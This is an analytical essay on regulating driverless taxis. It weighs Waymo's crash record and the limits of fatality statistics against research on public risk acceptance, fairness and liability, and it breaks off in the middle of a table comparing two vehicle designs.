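# Fairness, Moral Principles and Corporate Accountability in Regulating Dangerous Automated Systems

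## The decision to be made and the terms it needs

An autonomous vehicle drives itself, for all or part of a trip, without a person having to watch the road. The best-known examples are the driverless taxis that now carry paying passengers in several American cities. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation by level. These taxis are Level 4, meaning the machine does all the driving, but only under certain conditions, such as in a particular area or kind of weather. The assistance systems that private buyers can get, such as Ford's BlueCruise, are Level 2, meaning a person has to stay alert and be ready to take over.

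A company asks permission to run such taxis on public roads, and an official can refuse, agree, or agree with conditions. The taxis will hurt some people. Their passengers chose to get in, but the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers around them did not agree to the risk. In return, the company offers a probable fall in total injuries, since human drivers also hurt many people.

Automated cars have already killed and injured people. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, report that an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that a car from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes shut down. More recently, a car from Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the American record, hit a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

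### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about the company's request usually mix three questions, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. What makes people accept the machine? This is a matter of fact, and surveys, experiments and ridership figures can answer it.
2. What ought to settle the rules? This is a matter of ethics. A survey can report what people think the answer is, which is not the same as showing that they are right.
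3. Which rules work? This is a matter of design: whether a given rule makes the cars safer, gets injured people paid, or keeps a careless company off the road.

A July 2026 column by John Stossel in the magazine Reason shows how easily factual and ethical questions blur. Stossel cites insurance data in which Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims, and concludes from this that politicians who slow the cars down have blood on their hands. The New York state senator Luis Sepulveda, who wants a law requiring a human driver in every vehicle for hire, doubts the safety data but mainly objects that more than 100,000 people would lose their jobs, and says Waymo should pay for the disruption. Better crash statistics would settle the disagreement about safety but not the one about what a company owes to people whom its product makes worse off. Stossel's premise that fewer injuries are enough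 to justify allowing the cars is also an ethical claim, and he never defends it.

The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, is more careful and separates being safe from feeling safe. He describes a San Francisco power cut in which some Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights were out and blocked traffic. Nobody was hurt, yet the stalled cars made the news, while the roughly 115 Americans who die in crashes on an average day did not. Slotkin calls this a double standard. It is a psychological finding that people judge machines more harshly, but the claim that they are wrong to do so needs a further argument that harm from a company's product should count exactly as much as harm from a neighbour's driving. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies of public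 attitudes, warn researchers in this field against "conflating normative aspirations with empirical findings".

### Terms for the facts and terms for the ethics

Biały and colleagues define acceptance as willingness to use AI. They distinguish it from attitude, which is how favourably someone judges the technology, and from trust, which often shapes acceptance. This definition is too narrow for machines on public roads, because pedestrians encounter driverless cars without using them. Public acceptance has to cover people's willingness to ride in these machines, to share the road with them, or to let the authorities permit them. Someone might happily take a driverless taxi but not want many of them passing the local school, so researchers have to state which kind of willingness they measured.

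Perceived fairness is people's judgement that risks, benefits, decisions and redress are shared as they should be. It is a fact about those people. A moral principle is a standard that someone defends by argument, however many people hold it.

Most of the principles in this debate come from three families of moral theory. Consequentialism is the view that an act or a rule should be judged by its outcomes. Duty-based ethics holds that some acts are wrong whatever the outcome. Contractualism holds that rules must be justifiable to each person they affect.

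The outcome that matters most here is expected harm: the probability of each injury multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone exposed. In symbols,

H = Σᵢ Σₖ pᵢₖ × sₖ

where pᵢₖ is the probability that person i suffers injury k, and sₖ is the severity of that injury. The formula leaves somebody to choose the severities, since nothing in the crash data fixes how many broken wrists equal one death. It also hides who bears the harm. Suppose human driving produces 100 units of expected harm to people in cars and 20 to pedestrians, and a machine changes these to 40 and 30. The total falls from 120 to 70 while pedestrians end up half as badly off again as before. A consequentialist who counts only the total would approve. A contractualist would want to know what the company could say to the pedestrians.

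### Where driverless taxis run in late 2026

Waymo was in 14 US cities at the start of September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company says little about fleet sizes, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, and a few dozen each in San Antonio and Denver. In mid-October, Waymo opened its service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone with its app (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Two weeks later, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported further growth in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Waymo gave a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California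 Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Several Chinese cities also have fully autonomous passenger services, but as of October no such service had launched in Europe, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Uber and the British firm Wayve run what the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets as Europe weighs more self-driving* (2026) calls London's first self-driving taxi service. Wayve (2026) describes the rides as supervised, and a person sits in the car ready to intervene. The Transport Committee remained unconvinced that safety figures from American cities would apply to London's road network.

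### The crash record so far

The newest figures come from Waymo itself, which publishes a running comparison of its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million miles travelled without a human driver.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
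| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row amounts to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. For injuries to pedestrians, the counts are 7 and 93, respectively.

The denominator is miles that the vehicle travelled on surface streets in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It excludes motorways and the newer cities. The numerator is the number of vehicles in crashes of each type, whoever was at fault, so a crash that injures four people counts the same as a crash that injures one. The human benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, used this method at 56.7 million miles.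 For the injury row, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be roughly 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74% lower.

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, did an independent check on older and fewer miles. They read the reports that companies must file with the federal road safety agency for 2021 to 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. The gap varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in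 San Francisco, and Austin showed no advantage, though it had only two crashes. Judgements about what people would report are subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

The study is only partly independent, since the mileage came from Waymo and the crash narratives from the companies. It also covers only one operator. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so it is impossible to know how often their vehicles crash, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out. Cruise, for example, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the same test, but outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from that number. The evidence roughly supports the claim that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver on the streets studied, with drunk and distracted drivers included in that average. It does not establish that driverless cars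 in general are safer.

Empty cars complicate the injury figures because a taxi on its way to collect someone has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an unoccupied car. Among the more severe crashes that Jang compared, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of those with a human driver. Occupancy explained about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, which is a good reason to think most of the reduction is real. But Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's California miles now carry no passenger, so a rate per mile makes the service look safer than a rate per passenger trip would. Doubling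 Waymo's injury rate to allow for this would still leave it well below the human rate.

The benefit is also not equally certain for everyone on the street. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but that estimate is based on only three crashes. Its interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human rate. Newer figures show 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65, which is much more reassuring, but they come from Waymo itself.

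### What the record cannot yet show about deaths

Human drivers in the IIHS data had nearly seventy crashes with non-fatal injuries for every fatal one, so evidence about deaths builds up slowly. Waymo's safety page includes deaths in the serious-injury category and does not report them separately. The company says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

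Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers in their data had about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, which would mean 1.1 over the same distance. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be e^−1.1, or one in three.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman calculates how many miles a fleet must drive without a fatal crash to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet that is no safer would have only about a 5% chance (e^−3) of driving 300 million miles without one. Driving that far without a fatal crash would therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the fleet is at least as safe. Koopman's estimate that this would take Waymo twenty years is out of date, because it assumes 50,000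 rides a week and the company now gives about ten times as many. The required distance also depends on the human crash rate used. The IIHS rate is closer to one fatal crash per 45 million miles, which would lower the requirement to about 136 million, although that rate includes many faster roads than the ones Waymo mostly used.

Whatever the benchmark, the calculation assumes no deaths, and every death raises the mileage required. In August 2026, after Waymo's published data end, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count that ignores fault could include a death like that. A second difficulty, which Koopman also raises, is that a software update can introduce a new defect, so miles driven under the old software are weaker evidence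 of how safe the new software is. The cars also don't fail independently, because a defect in their shared software can endanger people wherever the fleet operates, whereas a bad human driver endangers only those near one car. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites.

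### An invented crash

Suppose that on a wet night a driverless taxi brakes too late at a marked crossing and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian, who has never used the service, survives with serious injuries. No one was driving the taxi remotely. Nobody disputes that the fleet has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. At first nobody outside the company knows why the taxi braked late. Rain may have confused a sensor, a recent update may have introduced a fault, or the pedestrian may have appeared so suddenly that no driver could have stopped.

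We cannot tell from the fleet's average which of these happened. Even the real record has little data on such conditions. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, two were on wet roads and one involved a pedestrian, and there are no mileage figures for rain or darkness to calculate a rate.

The pedestrian's claim for compensation depends on the kind of liability that applies. Negligence requires proof that someone took less care than the law demands, so the pedestrian would have to show, for instance, that the company skipped tests a careful operator would have run. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness, so the pedestrian would only have to show that the taxi caused the injuries. Product liability makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, so the two sides would argue over whether braking late in the rain was a defect or merely the limit of what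 a sound machine could do.

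## Finding out why people refuse a machine that is safer on average

The pedestrian in the invented crash could believe every figure in the fleet's safety record and still want the taxis off the road. An official needs to know why, because different reasons call for different remedies. Safer cars and better evidence should persuade people who refuse the cars because they expect to get hurt. But another fall in the crash rate will do little to persuade people who refuse because a company exposed them to danger without asking and may never pay for the damage. To address their objection, the official would do better to look at permits, insurance and supervision.

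### Two explanations and what each predicts

A rough equation makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a person's willingness to accept a machine is

A = a − bH + cG + dF

where H is the expected harm the person believes in, G is the benefit they expect, and F is how fair they think the arrangement is. The letter a is a starting level, and b, c and d are weights. If consequences drive acceptance, d is close to zero, and people's answers change only when H or G changes. If fairness drives it, d is large, and answers change with consent, liability or trust while H stays fixed. Both could be partly true. In that case the useful number is d/b, which gives the extra harm people would put up with in return for fairer terms.

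The equation is hard to test because H is a belief, and changing the rules can change it. A company that must pay for every injury has a reason to prevent injuries, so people who hear about a strict liability rule may conclude that the cars are safer. An effect of expected harm would then look like an effect of fairness.

The machine in the earlier example lowered total harm but raised the harm to pedestrians, so a pedestrian who refuses it may be protecting their own safety rather than objecting to unfairness. Refusals from people who know that their own risk has stayed the same or fallen would be better evidence for the fairness explanation.

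### Starr's attempt to read acceptance off the accident record

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from accident statistics, rather than by asking people, how much risk the public accepts in return for a given benefit. He assumed that society had reached, by trial and error, a sensible balance between the dangers and benefits of activities such as driving, flying and mining.

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) summarises Starr's results. Acceptable risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of the benefit, R ∝ B³, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous. Starr also concluded that the public would accept "voluntary" risks roughly 1,000 times as great as "involuntary" ones. This second claim combines the two explanations, since people would weigh harm against benefit but accept more risk for the same benefit when they had consented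 to it. A regulator who applied Starr's ratio to driverless taxis would set a limit on the risk to pedestrians 1,000 times stricter than the limit for passengers, who choose to ride.

Starr first derived the third-power relationship by comparing miners' accident rates with their wages. Starr then estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for a few other activities, drew one curve through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones, and took the factor of 1,000 from the gap between the curves.

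Otway and Cohen reanalyzed the same data and got different results. Miners would earn most of their wage even in a safe mine, because it pays for the work itself. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for that work, the remaining pay rose roughly linearly with risk. Larger mines also tended to pay more and have fewer accidents, the opposite of the pattern that extra pay for danger would produce.

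The curves for other activities were no more reliable. The voluntary data fitted a power of 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its position was arbitrary. Without it, the other three fitted roughly a sixth power.

With these exponents, the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk cannot be constant. If one kind of risk rises with B^1.8 and the other with B⁶, their ratio changes with B^−4.2, so it shrinks by a factor of about 18 each time the benefit doubles. At some point the curves cross.

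The benefit figures are also shaky. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, whereas Otway and Cohen got no more than about $100 by another reasonable method. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risk. The classification of activities is also debatable, since motor vehicles were on the involuntary curve.

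Treating past behaviour as acceptance has a more basic problem. Starr observed that more people travelled by car as cars became less dangerous, and took the level at which risk settled as society's judgement of what was tolerable. But while car travel grew about sevenfold, disposable income grew about fourfold in constant dollars, so many people may just have become able to afford a car. Otway and Cohen rejected Starr's number, but still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger play an important part in acceptance. Starr had attached caveats to the number that later readers often dropped.

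### Asking people to rate risks

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues used questionnaires instead. They asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say what level of risk would be acceptable for each. They also collected ratings of nine attributes, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily.

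Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this work and the studies that followed it in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. People considered most current risks too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's assumption that society had already found an acceptable balance. They did tolerate more risk from activities they thought highly beneficial, as Starr had claimed. Voluntariness was one influence on what people would accept, but familiarity, control, the potential for catastrophe, equity and knowledge of the risk also seemed to matter.

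People tend to rate voluntary hazards as controllable and well known too. To a pedestrian on a crossing, a driverless taxi is imposed, uncontrollable and unfamiliar. Because these attributes tend to occur together, ratings of whole hazards can't easily separate the lack of consent, which is a matter of fairness, from the unfamiliarity, which isn't.

The studies show that people can agree about deaths and still disagree about risk. When researchers asked laypeople to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were somewhat similar to the technical estimates. When asked about "risk", the same people also considered things like catastrophic potential and threats to future generations, while experts' risk ratings stayed close to the death counts. Kasperson (1988) similarly argues that the technical definition of risk, probability times magnitude, implies that society should be indifferent between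 a frequent small harm and a rare large one whenever the two products are equal. Most people's idea of risk is much broader.

People may react this way for reasons unrelated to fairness. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor caused no immediate deaths, and experts expected few if any later cancers, yet it greatly damaged the American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that people treat an accident as information about future trouble. This is reasoning about expected harm, and it applies with some force to taxis that all run the same software.

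*Risk within Reason* is harsher, arguing that society overreacts to some risks, including unlikely but vivid ones and those of frontier technologies, and neglects ordinary dangers such as cars and diet. Saying that society overreacts assumes that expected harm is the right measure, as does Slotkin's complaint of a double standard.

### How fair is safe enough?

Steve Rayner and Robin Cantor thought that researchers' usual question, "How safe is safe enough?", was the wrong one. In *How Fair Is Safe Enough?* (1987), they argued that risk in a society concerns relations between people at least as much as probabilities, and that regulators should expect conflict over how a society obtains consent to a technology, how it distributes liability, and which institutions people trust. They called this the fairness hypothesis.

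For a driverless taxi service, consent would mean that residents had an acceptable say before the company got its permit, even though nobody can ask every pedestrian. Liability would mean that people accept the rule for who compensates the pedestrian in the hypothetical crash. Trust would mean that people expect the company and its regulator to find out why the car braked late and to admit it if the software was at fault.

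The hypothesis grew out of cultural theory, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas founded. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, explain that a cultural theorist can accept the technical work of identifying hazards but object to what usually follows, when people assume without argument that the goal is to reduce the largest measured risks.

Cultural theory also holds that social groups differ in what they consider fair, so a liability rule that satisfies one group may offend another. *Fairness hypothesis and managing the risks of societal technology choices*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, concludes that a complex society can have no single answer to how much safety is adequate. A regulator who accepted this would have to find out which principles each group along a taxi route holds, and an average approval score for the city wouldn't be enough.

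The original evidence was thin. *Role of liability preferences in societal technology choices* describes a pilot study of nuclear power that used individual interviews and focus groups. It concluded that breaches of people's preferred liability principles may be a major source of conflict between groups. Such interviews can show that people care about liability, but not that changing the liability rule would raise acceptance if the danger stayed the same, because someone who distrusts a reactor's operator probably also thinks the reactor is more likely to fail.

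### How much safer the cars have to be

Another way to study the question is to measure how much safer people require a machine to be. If people cared only about total expected harm and believed the figures, they should accept a machine that is slightly safer than human drivers.

Industry leaders have guessed that the public wants far more than a vehicle that is safer on average. *Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020) cites the head of Toyota's research institute, who said that halving road deaths would not win people's trust, and Amnon Shashua, a maker of automated driving technology, who said that a thousandfold improvement was necessary. It also reports a much lower figure from Liu and colleagues (2019), who showed people different frequencies of death and recorded what share accepted each one. They found that the public would tolerate autonomous vehicles that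 were four to five times as safe as human drivers. The study measured whether people would tolerate a stated risk, not whether they would be willing to ride.

By Waymo's own figures, human drivers have 5.6 times the injury rate of its cars. At that ratio, the cars would already pass the threshold that Liu and colleagues found, though their threshold concerned deaths.

In 2018, Huang and colleagues recruited 412 people in The Hague and Delft, many of them near public car parks, for a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to them. The respondents chose among transport policies for 2045, when about half of all traffic would be self-driving. Each policy listed the yearly deaths from conventional cars, from technical failures of autonomous vehicles and from deliberate misuse such as hacking, along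 with a reduction in travel time. The experiment measured which policy people would have the government adopt and did not ask them for a threshold.

One group of 197 people first read the actual Dutch figures of about 600 road deaths a year, none of them caused by autonomous vehicles. Their choices fitted this equation:

V = −0.009 × (C + 1.54T + 2.22M) + 0.032R

A policy's attractiveness depended on the percentage cut in travel time and the number of deaths from conventional cars, technical failure (software faults) and misuse (hacking). A death from a software fault counted as much as 1.54 deaths from conventional cars, and a death from hacking as much as 2.22.

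If the weights still held when autonomous vehicles replaced all Dutch traffic, which is well beyond the range the experiment covered, the public would be indifferent between 600 deaths from human driving and about 390 from software faults, or about 270 from hacking. Deaths would have to fall by 35% if software faults caused them and by 55% if hacking did. Huang and colleagues themselves conclude that halving the number of deaths would be acceptable to the Dutch. An earlier Dutch choice experiment by Overakker (2017), which they set out to check, produced weights of about 4 for software faults and 5.5 for hacking, so these numbers depend heavily on the study's design.

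The respondents also cared about convenience. A 10% cut in travel time made up for about 36 deaths a year from conventional cars, calculated by dividing one weight by the other. This counts against the view that benefits play no real part in acceptance.

The experiment compares deaths one for one, so it holds the severity of the harm constant and shows that the cause still matters. This is evidence against the simple consequences explanation, but it is less clear whether it supports the fairness explanation. People may think a malicious killing is worse in itself than a death caused by a software fault. They may also fear that one successful hack could take over thousands of cars, a catastrophe that an annual figure would hide. The choices fit both readings, and participants learned nothing about consent or compensation.

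Judges also give extra weight to what caused an injury. In Rachlinski and Wistrich's study *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, judges awarded an average of $340,000 for an injury caused by an autonomous vehicle and $243,000 for the identical injury caused by a human driver, according to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

### Surveys that measure fairness more directly

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether moral concerns improve predictions of which uses of AI people find acceptable. The sample of 589 American adults matched the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person saw 12 uses from a list of 100. For each use, they ticked which of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability) and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

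The researchers predicted each use's average rating with a model fitted to the other 99 uses. The model explained 91.4% of the variation in ratings between uses when it included all five qualities, and 69.6% when it included only risk and benefit.

The drop of almost 22 percentage points suggests that people judge AI by more than its costs and benefits. But of the three added qualities, only reduced accountability resembles part of the fairness hypothesis. It mattered most for organisations' uses of AI and hardly at all for personal ones. In the organisational model, a rise from 10% to 60% in the share of people who say that a use reduces accountability lowers its predicted rating by about half a point. The same rise in the share who call the use unnatural lowers it by 1.3 points. This could mean that people object to driverless taxis more because they simply dislike machines in human roles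 than because they worry about who answers for the machines.

The study did not hold harm constant either. Uses that seemed to reduce accountability also tended to seem riskier (a correlation of 0.49), and ticking "risky" is only a crude measure of expected harm. The same people ticked the qualities just before they gave their verdicts, so they may have ticked faults to match a dislike they already had. Eriksson and colleagues checked for this by averaging the perceptions of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the differences, which is still a lot but below the 50% the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for success in their main test.

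In a doctoral thesis at the University of Bristol, *Social Justice and the Public Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles in South Korea* (2025), Yoo randomly assigned 800 people to scenarios that varied in the strength of the arguments, the credibility of the source, and whether the vehicles were private or public. Yoo then measured three kinds of perceived fairness: how benefits and burdens are distributed (distributive justice), how decisions are made (procedural justice), and how people are treated (interactional justice).

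Strong arguments increased all three. A credible source mainly increased perceived distributive justice, and ownership made no significant difference to these effects. People who saw the arrangement as more just were also more accepting of the vehicles, more inclined to use them and less inclined to join organised resistance. Acceptance of the vehicles in a person's own area was more closely tied to less resistance, while general acceptance was more closely tied to the intention to use them. A city's enthusiasm for the technology may therefore be a poor guide to how one neighbourhood will react, which matters to officials making decisions about particular streets.

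Random assignment supports the finding that better arguments make the vehicles seem fairer. It gives much weaker support to the claim that perceived fairness leads to acceptance, because Yoo did not assign people to fair and unfair arrangements. An argument that makes the vehicles seem fairer can also make them seem safer and more useful. In older risk studies reviewed by Slovic and colleagues, some people saw beneficial activities as low in risk and vice versa, so a favourable judgement of one quality does seem to influence judgements of others.

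Trust raises a similar difficulty. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults from a Pew Research Center survey into four groups by their views of AI. People who worried more about AI also saw more serious hazards on the roads near them. Their comparison of AI with human drivers instead followed their trust and had little to do with how worried they were. But trust may mean confidence that the machine works, which is a belief about expected harm, or confidence that a company will behave decently, which is closer to fairness.

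### Explanations that leave fairness out

Drivers may refuse a safer machine because they believe they are better than average. Someone who thinks they crash half as often as the average driver would expect no safety benefit from a car that cuts the average rate by 40%. To refuse a car as safe as Waymo's appear to be for this reason, a driver would need the more extreme belief that they crash less than a fifth as often as average. This explanation also doesn't cover pedestrians who object to the cars or passengers who prefer a human taxi driver to a driverless taxi, because their own driving skill is irrelevant in both cases.

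Dislike of algorithms would apply more widely. Someone might think that a machine should not make decisions that can kill, however well it makes them and whoever pays compensation. The weight of "unnatural" in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues fits this, although the survey covered all sorts of AI, mostly in uses unlike driving. If this dislike is the main reason people refuse, better compensation and public consultation will achieve less than officials expect.

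Novelty is the explanation with the best experimental evidence. Huang and colleagues gave a second group the same choices, but first showed each person an expert's forecast for 2045, with fewer deaths from conventional cars and some from autonomous ones. The extra weight on deaths from technical failure fell from 54% to 12%, which was indistinguishable from zero, and the extra weight on deaths from hacking fell from 122% to 71%. They think the first deaths stand out because people compare them with none. If so, the public would become less sensitive to these deaths as autonomous cars become more common.

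That is a fair reading, since people were randomly assigned to see a forecast. The evidence is weaker for the more specific claim that weights fall steadily as the forecast number of deaths rises. That trend was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded people who said they had ignored the forecast, about 41% of the second group. Excluding people because of an answer they gave afterwards undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. Hacking deaths also kept much of their extra weight, so novelty cannot fully explain that weight.

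Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI were somewhat more accepting of it, with a correlation of 0.22. We would expect this if people refuse AI because it is new, but people who like AI also use it more, which could explain the correlation.

Doubt about the figures is the explanation that a regulator could most easily mistake for stubbornness. Suppose a company says that its cars cause half as much harm as human drivers. A resident thinks there is one chance in five that the figures are badly wrong and that the cars actually cause three times as much. The resident's expected harm, relative to a human driver's, is

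0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0

so the cars offer this person no advantage at all. If the company claimed a fifth of the human harm, the result would be 0.76, and the resident would have a reason to accept. A public that demands cars much safer than human drivers may therefore be applying a discount to company claims, and it might relax the demand once an outsider had checked the data. In practice this discount is hard to separate from distrust of the company, which Rayner and Cantor would count under fairness. The test is whether people come round once they believe the number.

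### How a regulator could tell them apart

The studies differ greatly in how well they separate fairness from harm.

| Study | What differed between cases or people | Did expected harm stay constant? |
|---|---|---|
| Starr | Accident rates and benefits of existing activities | No |
| Slovic and colleagues | Many hazards, each with its own attributes | No |
| Rayner and Cantor | Preferred principles for nuclear power | No |
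| Liu and colleagues | Stated frequency of deaths | No, the researchers varied it on purpose |
| Huang and colleagues | Number and cause of deaths, travel time, background forecast | Yes, when comparing one death with another |
| Rachlinski and Wistrich | Human or machine driver | Yes, for the injury itself |
| Eriksson and colleagues | 100 uses of AI | No |
| Yoo | Arguments, source and ownership | Not necessarily, since arguments can change beliefs about safety |
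| Rafe and colleagues | People's general view of AI | No |

Testing the fairness hypothesis requires varying consent, liability or trust while keeping harm fixed, and none of these studies did that. A regulator could do it with a vignette experiment, in which people judge short written cases that differ in one or a few details. The participants should be residents, whether or not they use the taxis.

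Everyone would read about the same taxi service, with the same number of injuries to passengers and to pedestrians. Some versions of the description would say that the city had consulted residents before issuing the permit, and others that it had not. The versions would also differ in the compensation rule and in which body supervises the company. A separate set would keep all these terms fixed and change only the injury figures. If halving the injuries raised support for the permit by 5 percentage points and guaranteed compensation raised it by 15, the regulator would learn that d in the equation is well above zero, and roughly how many injuries it is equivalent to.

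This works only if readers of the different versions think the cars are equally dangerous, so the regulator should also ask how many injuries people expect. If the compensation rule raises support without changing the average estimate, a belief that the cars are safer is unlikely to be the reason. If the estimate also falls, the regulator can't separate the effect of fairness from that of perceived safety. The regulator shouldn't try to solve this by keeping only the people who accepted the stated figure, for the same reason that Huang and colleagues' smaller sample is weaker evidence than their full one.

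A few additions would test the rivals:

- For belief in one's own driving, ask people to rate it before they read anything, and compare drivers with people who never drive. The belief should affect willingness to ride much more than willingness to let others ride.
- For dislike of algorithms, include a version in which a person steers the taxi from a control room, with the same company, injury figures and compensation. Higher support for this version would mean that the machine itself puts people off.
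- For doubt about the figures, attribute the same number to the company in some versions and to an independent auditor in others, and check whether people believe it.

Novelty takes longer to test as a cause of opposition, because its effect should fade as people get used to the cars. The regulator could repeat the survey a year later, in a district where the service has run throughout and in a similar district without it. If opposition falls only where the cars run, familiarity is a plausible cause, provided the crash rate and the rules have not changed. Rising ridership would be a poor substitute for the second survey, because it counts only people who chose to ride, not those who still object to meeting the cars at a crossing.

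## Deciding how road risk may be shared

A driver who passes a cyclist has to decide how much room to leave. Moving further out protects the cyclist but brings the car closer to oncoming traffic. Krügel (2024) uses this case in the doctoral thesis *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* to show that drivers shift risk between other people all the time, even without an emergency. Braking hard also shifts risk, because it helps a car avoid the one in front but makes it more likely to be hit from behind.

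Human drivers make these choices by instinct, but a company makes them in advance for a whole fleet, so a tiny imbalance in each encounter eventually leads to crashes. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a patent in which a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To maximise overall safety, it would move away from the truck and towards the small car, presumably because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and small-car drivers slightly more, without the small-car drivers' consent. This is a risk transfer, a change that lowers risk for some people and raises it for others. If poorer people tend to own the smaller cars, it also moves risk from richer people to poorer ones.

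Goodall also reproduces a table from a Google patent. An autonomous vehicle is stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could move left for a better view. The table gives each bad event a magnitude and a probability, and multiplies them. Hitting a pedestrian scores 100,000 × 0.001% = 1, and the four possible crashes add up to 6.5. But if the car is due to turn right at the light, moving left would interfere with the turn, which scores 50. The numbers are only illustrations, and Google may never have used them in a car. Still, anyone who chose these numbers would be deciding that interfering with the turn matters nearly eight times as much as all the crash risks together.

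A car may be able to protect other people without adding much risk for its passengers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada et al., 2026) simulated 683 traffic scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway, with the car set to minimise its own risk, the risk to other road users, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others gave the worst combined result, because it put so much risk on the car. The planning software estimated these risks itself, and the other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, so the trade-off could be better or worse on a real street.

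### Two designs and three rules

Suppose human drivers in some region kill 100 people a year, and a regulator can replace all those drivers with one of two automated vehicle designs. Design A keeps well clear of other vehicles but passes closer to the kerb. Design B leaves more room for pedestrians and cyclists but has more collisions with other vehicles.

| Deaths per year | In vehicles | On foot or bicycle | Total |
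|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Design A | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Design B | 55 | 25 | 80 |

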